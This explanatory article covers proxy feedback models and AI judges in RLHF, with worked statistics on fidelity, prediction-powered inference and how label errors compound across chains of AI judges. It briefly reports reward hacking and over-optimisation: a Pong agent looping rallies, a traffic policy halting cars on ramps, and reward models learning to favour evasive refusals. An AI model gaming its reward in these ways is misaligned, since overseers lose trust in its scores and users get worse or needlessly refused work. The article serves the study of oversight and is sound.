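# Proxy feedback models trained on expert judgements, and how errors compound when AI judges learn from AI-generated labels

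## What a proxy feedback model is and how it is trained

A proxy feedback model is a machine-learning model that judges an AI system's outputs in place of a human expert. Developers need one because reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training a language model, requires a verdict on every output the model tries, and a single run produces far more outputs than an expert has time to read. So the expert judges a small sample, the proxy learns from that sample to predict the expert's verdicts, and its predictions guide the rest of the training. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy.

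Training can require far more graded outputs than a human expert could readily supply. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained one language model to write short stories and another to plan experiments for AI alignment research proposals. A stronger AI model stood in for the expert, so they could collect as many scores as they wanted. Training directly on those scores took up to about 100,000 graded outputs per task. At ten minutes each, grading that many would take a person more than eight years of full-time work. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* lists medicine, education and law among the fields where expert data exist but are sparse. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable Oversight as a Quantitative Rather Than Qualitative Problem*, suggests that labels may become even scarcer, because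 if larger models learn more from each label, the best way to train powerful early systems may be to buy many fewer labels and spend much more on each.

All this assumes an expert who judges well but has too little time. The problem is harder when nobody can judge the output reliably. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. More human labels do not help much there because the labels are unreliable, so researchers have turned to other methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a judge. A proxy mainly helps when experts lack time, since it can apply their judgement to more outputs but cannot supply judgement that nobody has. The two problems overlap, though, because an expert with too little time can also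 be unreliable, as when a mathematician who needs a week to find the flaw in a proof has only an hour.

### Origins

The modern form of the idea dates from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People without special training watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a proxy that gives each output a number, and then used the reward model to train the agent. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification, in which an expert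 splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI system answer those, and the system learns from the expert's combined answer. To reduce the expert's work, they trained a "human predictor" to imitate the expert's part, and they kept updating it because the answers it had to work with changed as the system improved. The method needed tens of thousands of examples, where ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions, but the tasks were toy problems and the "expert" was a hand-written algorithm. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used a language model instead of people for part of the labelling. Guided by written principles, the model compared pairs of responses for harmlessness, and its judgements helped to train the reward model.

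### The pipeline, step by step

Training begins with an expert judging some of a batch of outputs from the policy. The judgement may be a score, a choice between two outputs or a written critique. In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues asked for choices because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Ye and Benton collected critiques that each ended in a score out of 100.

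Companies often hire annotators for this step, and it is not always clear whose standard the annotators apply. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators might have in this pipeline, commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators may apply the system designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule them at will. They may provide independent evidence about some fact. Or they may have the authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave. The annotators' role determines what counts as an error. A proxy can be wrong about what a particular designer would have said, or about a fact, but if a panel's vote sets the standard, a panellist who dissents has not made a mistake.

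The developers build the proxy from most of the judged outputs and keep the rest to test it. Then the policy writes several new outputs for each prompt, the proxy scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the policy's weights. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the core of the update is to make each output more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, which is how far its score lies above or below the average. If the proxy gives four stories on the same prompt 58, 62, 70 and 74 points, the average is 66 and the advantages are −8, −4, +4 and +8. The update favours the last two stories, and pushes twice as hard for the 74 as for the 70. Many developers also keep a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage and subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from that copy. The policy then writes new stories, and the cycle repeats,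 often thousands of times.

Training uses only each story's distance from the average score, so a proxy that gives every story twenty points too many does no harm, but one that ranks the stories wrongly does. Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy's score still rises while the expert's score falls. It happens because the update strengthens the qualities the proxy overrates as well as those that are really good.

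### The forms a proxy takes

The classic proxy is a scalar reward model. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and the output into a single number. To train it on choices between pairs they use a statistical model of comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each output has a hidden strength p, and output A beats output B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score r, which can be any number, this becomes

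P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Training then minimises, over all the pairs that the expert judged,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the model currently gives story A a score of 1.2 and story B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the expert prefers A is σ(0.8) = 0.69. If the expert does prefer A, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the expert prefers B, which the model gave a probability of only 0.31, the loss is 1.17. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap is one minus the probability the model gave the expert's actual choice. That is 0.31 if the expert prefers A and 0.69 if the expert prefers B, so training pushes hardest on the gap where the model was most wrong. If the expert chose A and further training widens the gap to 2.0, the predicted probability rises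 to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the gaps or the loss, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. The loss also doesn't depend on why the expert preferred A.

Developers can make a prompted judge without changing a model's weights. They give an ordinary language model the output and instructions for grading it, sometimes with a few graded examples or a rubric, which spells out what to look for and how much it should count. A language model that grades or compares outputs in this way is called an AI judge. Ye and Benton had the stand-in expert write rubrics from ten outputs and their gradings, much as an expert might write down marking guidelines. For the story task, they generated twenty candidate prompts, compared each one's verdicts with the expert's on 800 stories, and averaged the verdicts of the best three. Writing the rubrics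 took hardly any of the expert's time, most of which went on choosing between prompts and watching for over-optimisation.

Developers can also fine-tune a judge (train it further) to write out its reasoning before it gives a score. Ye and Benton did this by training the proxy on the expert's complete gradings, including the critique and deliberation. Fine-tuning at first tended to worsen the match with the expert, so they started with thousands of gradings (3,000 to 20,000 for the stories). In one variant, they showed the proxy the expert's critique of a story, had it write its own grading, discarded every grading that mentioned the critique it had been shown, and trained on the rest. The critiques worked as well without the expert's scores as with them. This is encouraging for work with human experts, because some would rather explain what is wrong with a text than score it.

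The best form depends on the test. Lambert writes that judges that generate text tend to score lower than existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly measure verdicts on a fixed set of outputs. When Ye and Benton trained a policy against each kind of model, using the same amount of expert data for both, the policy over-optimised sooner against the scalar model.

### Measuring fidelity

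Fidelity is how closely the proxy's judgements match the expert's on a stated set of outputs. The set has to be stated because a proxy may match the expert well on clumsy early stories and badly on polished later ones.

Percent agreement, the share of cases in which both give the same verdict, is the simplest measure and can flatter a proxy badly. Suppose an expert approves 90 of 100 outputs, the proxy also approves 90, and the two agree on 84. Graders who each approved 90 per cent at random would already agree on 82 on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa takes out this agreement by chance:

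κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low figure is fair because this proxy catches only two of the ten outputs that the expert rejected. Coyne also lists Fleiss' kappa, which handles larger panels, and Krippendorff's alpha, which also handles missing labels and graded scales. Teams often use these figures to check whether their annotators agree with one another. High agreement between annotators does not establish fidelity, because annotators with the same blind spot will miss the same errors.

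For numerical scores the usual measure is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when one grader's scores rise in exact proportion to the other's. Ye and Benton compute it mainly on advantages, prompt by prompt, and then average over the prompts. A correlation over all the raw scores can mislead if a grader favours certain groups of outputs, for example everything written on a cheerful topic. They also give an argument for why this figure should matter to training. If a small training step changes each output's probability in proportion to the proxy's advantage, then

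change in the expert's average score ≈ η × average of (expert's score × proxy's advantage),

where η is the size of the step. The right-hand side is positive when the two graders' advantages are positively related, so even a mediocre proxy should move the policy in a good direction at first. The approximation covers one small step under simplified assumptions, and in some of their runs the expert's score fell while the correlation was still positive. They needed on the order of 1,000 graded outputs to measure the correlation cleanly, which is a lot for a measure of how well one is saving expert time.

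No proxy can correlate perfectly with an inconsistent expert. The stand-in expert in the story experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, gave the same story scores that varied with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. If the stories' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a flawless proxy would correlate with a single grading at about 0.91. If the stories are more alike, with a standard deviation of 5 points, that correlation drops to about 0.74. A modest correlation may therefore reflect the expert's inconsistency as much as the proxy's errors.

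### Random and systematic error

The scatter in those repeated gradings is random error, which raises the score as often as it lowers it. Ye and Benton had the proxy grade each story six times and averaged the scores. If the six errors are independent, averaging reduces the random error to about 41 per cent of its size in a single grading.

Human labellers also make mistakes on easy cases, and the plain Bradley-Terry loss penalises the model heavily for these unpredictable errors. If the model scores the better of two clips 8 points higher and the human picks the other one, the loss is 8. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the human answers at random, which changes the predicted probability to 0.9 × σ(gap) + 0.05. This reduces the loss for the same mistake to about 3, so a few wrong clicks no longer distort the scores.

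Systematic error recurs on the same kind of case. If a judge adds five points to every story with a sad ending, averaging repeated gradings of a story won't remove them. A policy trained against that judge will also write more sad endings, because they are rewarded. Two proxies can therefore have the same correlation with the expert, yet one can be much safer to train against because less of its disagreement with the expert is systematic.

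### From one judge to the next

Once a proxy has been trained on an expert's judgements, it can label outputs at little cost, and developers can form a chain by training a second judge on those labels. Gold labels are labels that people have verified, silver labels are labels from AI models, and a label generation is each step in which one judge's labels train the next. Bai and colleagues built an early relative of such a chain, which started from written principles and examples instead of expert verdicts. They trained their reward model on a mix of 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

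Errors can start with the expert's own judgements. In earlier work, Bai and colleagues had asked crowdworkers simply to choose the more harmless response, and a canned refusal is harmless. They think it likely that these labels taught their earlier reward models to favour evasive answers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its research agenda, *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, that a reward model can learn from flawed human judgements to systematically approve subtly incorrect or harmful outputs.

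AISI distinguishes this label error from generalisation error, which arises when the proxy scores outputs unlike those it was trained on. Christiano and colleagues saw a clear case in their 2017 experiments when they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. In the video game Pong, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the goal, so the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

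Reusing labels is a third way for errors to enter. A second judge trained on the first judge's labels cannot distinguish the first judge's mistakes from the expert's verdicts, and it adds mistakes of its own. The effect on fidelity depends on where those mistakes fall. Suppose the first judge agrees with the expert on 90 per cent of pairs, and the second judge agrees with the first on 90 per cent. If the second judge's disagreements with the first all fall on pairs that the first had right, the second agrees with the expert on 80 per cent of pairs. If they are independent of the first judge's mistakes, the figure is 82 per cent, and if they correct all of those mistakes, it is 100 per cent. The two agreement rates are the same in all three cases, so a developer has to compare the second judge with the expert again to measure its fidelity.

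## Statistical theory: how much a few expert labels can do

Suppose an expert has graded 200 of a policy's stories, and an AI judge can grade as many more as the developer wants. If the developer only needs to estimate the stories' average quality, statisticians can calculate almost exactly how much the judge's grades will improve on an estimate from the expert's grades alone. The known results for training a better policy are weaker and depend on what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

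### Measuring quality with a biased judge

An average over many judge scores has little random error, but it keeps all of the judge's systematic error, which can even reverse a ranking. For example, the answer key for 100 yes/no questions might come from a judge that got only 80 of them right. Model A answers the same 80 correctly and 5 more, and model B answers the same 80 correctly and 15 more. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so when a model and the judge are both wrong, they agree. A therefore matches the key on 95 questions, while B, the better model, matches it on only 85.

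Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that this reversal always happens on yes/no tasks when the evaluated models get right everything the judge gets right. They also graded ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key. Those answers were 79 per cent correct, and the resulting ranking was badly scrambled. Even a judge that agrees with the expert on 95 per cent of outputs can give one model an average score 5 points too high and another 5 points too low, so only gaps of more than 10 points are safe. Random errors do much less harm. A simulated judge that was right only 60 per cent of the time, but erred at random, kept the ranking almost intact.

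Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the expert's few labels to remove the judge's bias. Angelopoulos and colleagues published the general method in 2023, and Chaganty and colleagues had proposed an equivalent one for language systems in 2018. The developer averages the judge's scores over a large number N of outputs, then adds the average difference between expert and judge on the n outputs that both have graded:

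estimate = average of judge's score (over N outputs) + average of (expert's score − judge's score) (over n outputs).

If the judge's average over 20,000 stories is 71, and the expert's scores on the 200 shared stories are on average 6 points below the judge's, the estimate is 65. It is right on average whatever the judge's bias, provided the 200 stories are a random sample from the same pool. Its variance, which measures how much it would scatter if one repeated the exercise, is

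variance = Var(judge's score) / N + Var(expert's score − judge's score) / n.

With enough judge scores, the first term becomes negligible. The second depends on how strongly the two graders' scores are correlated. Suppose both graders' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points (a variance of 100). If their correlation r is 0.9, the difference has a variance of only 20. If r is 0.4, the difference has a variance of 120, which is more than the original 100, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

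One can avoid that loss by taking a weighted average of the PPI estimate and the expert's plain average. In this example, with unlimited judge scores, the best weight on the PPI estimate equals r. More generally, the best weighting brings the variance down to

variance = (1 − r²) × Var(expert's score) / n,

so n expert labels do the work of n / (1 − r²). At r = 0.7 the factor is 1 / 0.51, or about 2, and the 200 graded stories are worth about 390. At r = 0.9 it is 1 / 0.19, or about 5.3, and they are worth about 1,050. The judge's labels bring diminishing returns. With r = 0.9 and ten judge scores for every expert score the factor is 3.8, with a hundred it is 5.05, and no number of them will take it past 5.3.

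The expert's own inconsistency also limits the gain. Even a flawless judge could reach correlations of just 0.91 and 0.74 with Ye and Benton's stand-in expert, where the factor is only about 6 and 2.2, respectively.

### The factor-of-two limit

For scores that are simply pass or fail, Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can get more out of the same labels unless it models how the scores depend on the prompt. The gain therefore depends on how high r can be, and they find that r can't be very high when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates.

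Their theorem assumes that the judge agrees with the expert on at least half of the outputs, and that this agreement rate is no higher than the evaluated model's pass rate. The second assumption represents the idea that the judge is no more accurate than the model, and it fits best where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. Under these assumptions, r² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the value of the expert's labels, which saves at most half of them.

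For example, if an expert passes 900 of 1,000 outputs and fails 100, a judge that agrees with the expert 90 per cent of the time makes 100 mistakes, as many as there are failures. In the best case, the judge catches every failure and its only mistakes are rejections of good outputs. Then only half of its 200 rejections are right, r² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8. If it instead misses 50 failures and rejects 50 good outputs, the factor drops to 1.25. As the model improves, its failures become rarer, but a judge that is no more accurate than the model still makes at least as many mistakes as there are failures. In the yes/no case where the model gets right everything that the judge gets right, the limit is only 1.125.

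Asking the judge for a probability instead of a verdict helps somewhat, but under a matching assumption PPI still cannot multiply the effective number of labels by more than two. The gains in practice are often smaller. On MMLU, the factor exceeded two only when the strongest models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B and, slightly, when Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities for a model about 5 per cent less accurate than itself. On MT-Bench, where human experts choose between two chatbots' answers, the factor with GPT-4 as judge came close to two for some models but never reached it. Earlier applications of PPI to language models had rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50 per cent. These models are old now, but the limit depends on how the judge compares with the evaluated model, and a developer testing a new frontier model is likely to have a judge no better than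 that model.

The limit is higher when the judge is better than the model. If the judge makes a fraction ε of the model's mistakes, it can multiply the value of the labels by at most 2/ε, so a judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes could in principle multiply it by up to eight. A judge can be better than the model when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, when there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge, or when a strong judge grades a smaller and cheaper model.

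A developer can also apply PPI separately to each subject, since a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some subjects. Dorner and colleagues tried this on the 57 subjects of MMLU. With GPT-4 judging two stronger models, no subject reached a factor of two. Even with Claude judging the weaker GPT-4, only six did.

Another way round the limit is to use outside knowledge about the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, using how often it passes good outputs and how often it passes bad ones. Suppose a judge is known to pass 90 per cent of good outputs and 20 per cent of bad ones. If it passes 76 per cent overall, then 80 per cent of the outputs must be good, because 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. This calculation needs no new expert labels, but it assumes that the known error rates hold for the model being evaluated.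 If the judge instead passes 40 per cent of that model's bad outputs, only 72 per cent of the outputs are good. The paper includes a version that lets the error rates differ between groups of outputs, since a judge is often more accurate on some groups than on others.

### Why training needs more than a corrected average

PPI's correction is a single number, and adding the same number to every story's score does not change the training update. For training, the developer needs to know which outputs the judge scores incorrectly.

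In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward hackable if it ranks some pair of policies one way and the true reward ranks them the other way. They show that if the set of possible policies is large enough, a proxy judge can avoid this only by ranking every policy exactly as the true reward does or by rating all policies the same, which makes it useless.

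The reason is that policies can be mixed. Say the expert's average scores for policies A, B and C are 1, 0.7 and 0, and the proxy's are 1, 0.5 and 0. The two agree on the order. Now consider a policy that acts like A 60 per cent of the time and like C the rest. It scores 0.6 with both graders, which is above B's proxy score but below B's expert score. If A, B and C were the only policies available, the proxy would be safe. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a corrected theorem that, under a mild condition, some imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies. But a language model's probabilities can shift by tiny amounts, so in practice its set of policies is closer to the large case, where such mixtures are available. Some expert labels are therefore needed during training, and the question is how few are enough.

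### When proxy labels reduce the expert labels needed

*When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* considers a small set of comparisons from an expert and a large set from a less skilled rater, who might be a person or a model. Its running example is an experienced doctor and a student doctor. The rater's labels alone can at best produce the policy the rater would want. Pooling the two sets doesn't help much either, because the rater's labels far outnumber the expert's. The paper gives four conditions under which most of the learning can still come from the large set. The conditions compare the policy that best satisfies the expert with the policy that best satisfies the rater, where each policy is penalized for straying from the same starting model.

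The expert and the rater must sort prompts into the same groups, so that two prompts get the same answer from one whenever they get the same answer from the other. In the paper's example, two students in their twenties each describe a morning headache. A student doctor blames stress and prescribes painkillers for both. An experienced doctor knows that a morning headache can be a sign of a tumour and orders a blood test for both. The student doctor makes the same mistake for a recognisable group of patients, so a few expert labels can correct the treatment for the whole group. The condition probably fails for crowd workers with no medical training. It would also fail for a student doctor who prescribed painkillers for every headache, whatever the time of day, because those labels would not separate the patients who need a test from the rest.

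The rater's range must also include everything the expert would advise. A student doctor who knows all the valid treatments but gives some of them to the wrong patients meets this condition. A rater who has never heard of an electrocardiogram fails it, because the expert would recommend one to a heart patient and the rater's labels would never include that advice.

The theory assumes that responses can be described by a small number D of coordinates, with similar responses at nearby points. This is plausible for medical advice, since only a tiny fraction of possible word strings are valid medical advice. For an assistant that has to write poems, fix code and draft contracts, there may be no small D, and then most of the reduction in expert labels disappears.

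Finally, if the rater responds to two prompts in nearly the same way, the expert must not respond to them in very different ways. This holds if the student doctor's doses are a little off but go up and down with the experienced doctor's. It fails if the student gives almost the same dose to two patients, one of whom has kidney disease and must not take the drug. The paper also rules out raters who might be adversarial.

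The conference slides for *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* combine the grouping and smoothness conditions in one inequality:

distance between the expert's responses to two prompts ≤ L × distance between the rater's responses to them,

where L is a fixed number. This asks for slightly less, because the rater may now distinguish prompts that the expert treats alike. He still may not merge prompts that the expert keeps apart.

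These conditions allow some systematic errors that look serious. Suppose a rater adds the same bonus for length whatever the prompt. The bonus shifts the ideal response to every prompt in a predictable way, and one can undo the shift without knowing the prompt. The grouping and smoothness conditions therefore hold, and the only concern is whether the rater's range still includes the short answers that the expert wants. A rater who can't tell a sound argument from a subtly flawed one may do less visible damage, but if he merges cases that the expert separates, no one can recover the distinction from his labels.

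If all the conditions hold, training has two stages. The developer first trains a model on the rater's labels. Its encoder turns a prompt into a point with D coordinates, and its decoder turns such a point into a response. The developer then freezes both and trains a small adapter between them on the expert's labels. In the medical example, the encoder identifies the kind of patient, the adapter replaces the student's choice of treatment with the experienced doctor's, and the decoder writes the advice.

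The adapter is much easier to learn than a whole policy. The number of expert comparisons that guarantees a good result grows roughly as (c/ε)^D, where ε is the tolerated error and c depends on the smoothness constants. Without the rater's labels, the exponent is the much larger number of dimensions needed to represent the prompts. If c/ε is 10, increasing the exponent from 3 to 30 raises this term from 10³ to 10³⁰.

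Both figures are numbers of labels that suffice, so the theorem gives a better guarantee with the rater's labels but doesn't prove that training without them needs more. The formula is also no use for planning a budget, because it gives about 2.7 billion expert comparisons even with only two coordinates, an error of 0.1 and all the smoothness constants set to 1. The analysis also assumes that the first stage has worked perfectly, which is reasonable only if the rater's labels are very plentiful.

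The slides give one example that meets the conditions, a synthetic task with three possible responses. The rater's policy is the expert's with all log-probabilities divided by 5 and then rescaled. If the expert's policy gave the three responses probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the rater's would give them about 0.44, 0.31 and 0.25. This rater is underconfident but ranks everything correctly, which is a much milder fault than most developers have to worry about. The conditions are more useful as a guide to hiring, where they suggest paying for raters who can recognise the same distinctions as the expert, even if they often draw the wrong conclusion.

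The choice of comparisons also affects how many labels a reward model needs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) builds on a result that the number depends on the margin, the difference in quality between the two outputs in a pair, and on how well the pairs connect the outputs with one another. When the margin is large, a reward model can rank the pair correctly even if its learned scores are less accurate. If the expert compares story A with B and story C with D but never compares across the two pairs, a reward model can't learn from the labels alone whether A is better than C.

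### A policy that changes during training

All the gains described so far assume a fixed source of outputs. PPI measures r on one model's outputs, and the two-stage method uses pairs drawn from the starting model. But reinforcement learning changes the policy in response to the judge, moving it towards outputs the judge overrates.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Put both graders' scores on a scale where the starting policy's outputs have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One can then write

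judge's score = r × expert's score + √(1 − r²) × remainder,

where the remainder is whatever the judge rewards that is uncorrelated with the expert's score on those outputs. At r = 0.7 the two coefficients are 0.70 and 0.71. Suppose training raises the judge's average score by 1, and does so by raising the remainder by 2. The expert's average must then have changed by (1 − 1.43) / 0.7, which is a fall of about 0.6. The same correlation that doubled the value of the expert's labels for measurement is compatible with training that makes the policy clearly worse.

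*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a traffic simulation in which a policy optimised against a proxy reward made cars stop indefinitely on motorway on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do. The proxy had correlated well with the true reward in ordinary driving, but not in situations that ordinary driving never reached. The paper proves a lower bound on the improvement in true reward and recommends penalising the policy for entering situations that the starting policy was unlikely to reach.

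Even a small fault in the proxy can lead to a poor policy. To test a method for repairing proxies with feedback, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) generated three small decision problems and added bonuses, chosen to do harm, to just three state-action transitions in each. The best policies under the faulty rewards ranked between the 12th and 19th percentiles of true performance, while the reference policy ranked at the 40th.

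*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) studies direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. If each round uses a large enough batch of fresh comparisons of the current policy's outputs, the policy approaches its target exponentially fast in the number of rounds, because every improvement makes the next batch more informative. Any method that uses only comparisons of the starting policy's outputs is slower. This is a good argument for spreading expert labels across training. The proof covers a simple class of policies and comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model, so it doesn't show what happens when most of the fresh labels come from a judge with systematic errors.

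The source of the small, trusted set of labels matters just as much. If another AI judge had graded the 200 stories, PPI would correct the average towards that judge's opinion, and the calculated variance would look just as reassuring.

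## Statistical theory: how errors pass from one judge to the next

The agreement rates between neighbouring judges in a chain set limits on how often the last judge agrees with the expert. As the example with two judges showed, these rates alone don't determine the exact figure, but they do under some further assumptions.

### Disagreement along a chain

On a yes/no question, the last judge can differ from the expert only if at least one judge along the way changed the label. The last judge's disagreement with the expert, e, therefore can't exceed the sum of the disagreements at each step:

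e ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ.

Here e₁ is the first judge's disagreement with the expert, and each later term is a judge's disagreement with its predecessor. The last judge's disagreement with the expert reaches this sum only if every change falls on an output whose label was still right, because changing a wrong label restores the expert's verdict.

If the errors are independent, one can calculate e exactly. Write yes as +1 and no as −1, and multiply each judge's label by its predecessor's. The result is +1 when they agree and −1 when they don't, so it averages 1 − 2eᵢ over all outputs. Multiplying these results along the whole chain makes the intermediate labels cancel, because each occurs twice, and leaves the last judge's label times the expert's. For independent errors, the average of a product is the product of the averages, so

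1 − 2e = (1 − 2e₁) × (1 − 2e₂) × … × (1 − 2eₖ).

The formula holds only if each judge is as likely to change a yes to a no as a no to a yes. Otherwise its changes would depend on the labels it receives, and therefore on earlier mistakes. Each judge must also be equally likely to change a label whether earlier judges got that output right or wrong. For two judges that each disagree 10 per cent of the time, the formula gives 18 per cent disagreement, which matches the 82 per cent agreement in the earlier example.

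Now take a first judge that disagrees with the expert on 20 per cent of outputs, followed by four successors that each depart from their predecessor on 5 per cent:

| Judge | Lowest possible disagreement with the expert | If errors are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| First successor | 15% | 23% | 25% |
| Second successor | 10% | 26% | 30% |
| Third successor | 5% | 28% | 35% |
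| Fourth successor | 0% | 30% | 40% |

When errors are independent, 1 − 2e shrinks by a tenth with each successor, where e is the disagreement rate. Disagreement therefore passes 40 per cent at the eleventh successor and approaches 50 per cent, the rate a coin toss would give.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

The independent formula treats a new judge's departures from the labels it receives as random, but training usually makes them more systematic. Researchers call the model that supplies the labels the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. If a teacher labels 1,000 very similar good stories, it might call 200 of them bad at random. A student that can't tell the stories apart has to give them all the same verdict, and calling them all good fits the labels best. The student then agrees with its teacher on 800 stories and with the expert on all 1,000.

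If a teacher labels every story with a sad ending as bad, its student will tend to learn the same rule, because doing so helps it fit the labels.

The first judge's 20 per cent error rate could combine systematic and random errors. For example, the judge might always be wrong on a recognisable 8 per cent of outputs and make random mistakes on about 13 per cent of the rest, which adds 12 points. A student with plenty of labels and no errors of its own would learn the first judge's majority verdict on each kind of output, so it would be wrong only on the systematic 8 per cent. It would disagree with the first judge on 12 per cent of outputs and be right each time. The formula for independent errors would put the student's error rate at 27 per cent.

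This gain comes only once, because the student's labels contain no random error for a second student of the same kind to average out. If each of three further successors added a new systematic error on 2 per cent of the outputs that were still right, the last one would be wrong on 14 per cent of outputs.

Averaging out random errors also takes more labels. Imagine a weak pattern in the data, such as a slight tendency of the expert to prefer stories with fewer characters. If random errors flip a share e of the labels, the correlation between the pattern and the labels shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. The number of labels needed to detect a weak correlation grows with one over its square, so the developer needs about

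1 / (1 − 2e)²

times as many labels. That is 2.8 times as many if 20 per cent of labels are wrong at random, 25 times at 40 per cent and 100 times at 45 per cent. AI labels are often cheap enough to make this a good bargain, but buying more of them does nothing about the systematic 8 per cent. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves a related result, that training on biased labels from a weaker model does not in general converge on the right answer.

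It can be hard to tell which errors are random. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that when the teacher is a model, the label errors come from the teacher itself rather than from an outside process. The teacher mislabels certain inputs and would mislabel them again. Such errors average out only if the student can't predict them from the features it uses, so an error that is effectively random for one student may be systematic for another.

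### Conditions for correcting a teacher

In 2023, Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4 outperformed the much weaker GPT-2 after training on GPT-2's labels. They called this effect weak-to-strong generalisation.

Lang and colleagues use neighbouring inputs, such as paraphrases of the same review, to explain how a student can avoid copying its teacher's mistakes. If the student gives all the paraphrases the same verdict, copying the teacher's mistake on one means getting the others wrong too. When the teacher labelled many of the others correctly, copying the mistake makes the student fit the labels worse overall.

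Their theorem measures how closely the correctly and wrongly labelled inputs are connected with a number c. If c is 0.85, any sufficiently large set that makes up 20 per cent of the correctly labelled reviews, and that the student gets right, has neighbours among at least 17 per cent of the wrongly labelled ones. For a student that treats all neighbours alike and fits the teacher's labels closely enough,

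student's error ≤ student's disagreement with teacher + teacher's error × (1 − 1.5c).

With c = 0, this is the rule that disagreements at most add up. Once c exceeds two thirds, the last term is negative and the student can be provably better than its teacher.

They tested this on film reviews with a very crude teacher. It called a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. On negative reviews, the teacher was wrong 11 per cent of the time and the student at most 4 per cent over five training runs. On positive reviews, the teacher was wrong 33 per cent of the time and the student up to 35 per cent. The estimated c was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones, so the theory predicted the difference. These estimates come from a random search that may miss the worst-connected sets, so the resulting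 bounds are less certain than the theorem.

The student in this test used a pretrained model's representation of the text. A student that only counted words could have fitted the labels perfectly by looking for "incredible" and "horrible", and would have copied every mistake. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this work and traces the gain to examples that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. The teacher labels these examples using the easy pattern, and the student learns the hard pattern from them.

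Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a bound for numerical scores, with error measured as the average squared difference:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − student's misfit,

where the misfit is the squared difference between the student's scores and its teacher's. If the teacher's error is 20 and the misfit is 12, the student's error is at most 8. The proof is geometric. The student is the point closest to the teacher within the set of scoring functions it can learn. If this set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, and also contains the expert's scoring function, then the angle at the student between the teacher and the expert is at least 90 degrees. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the inequality.

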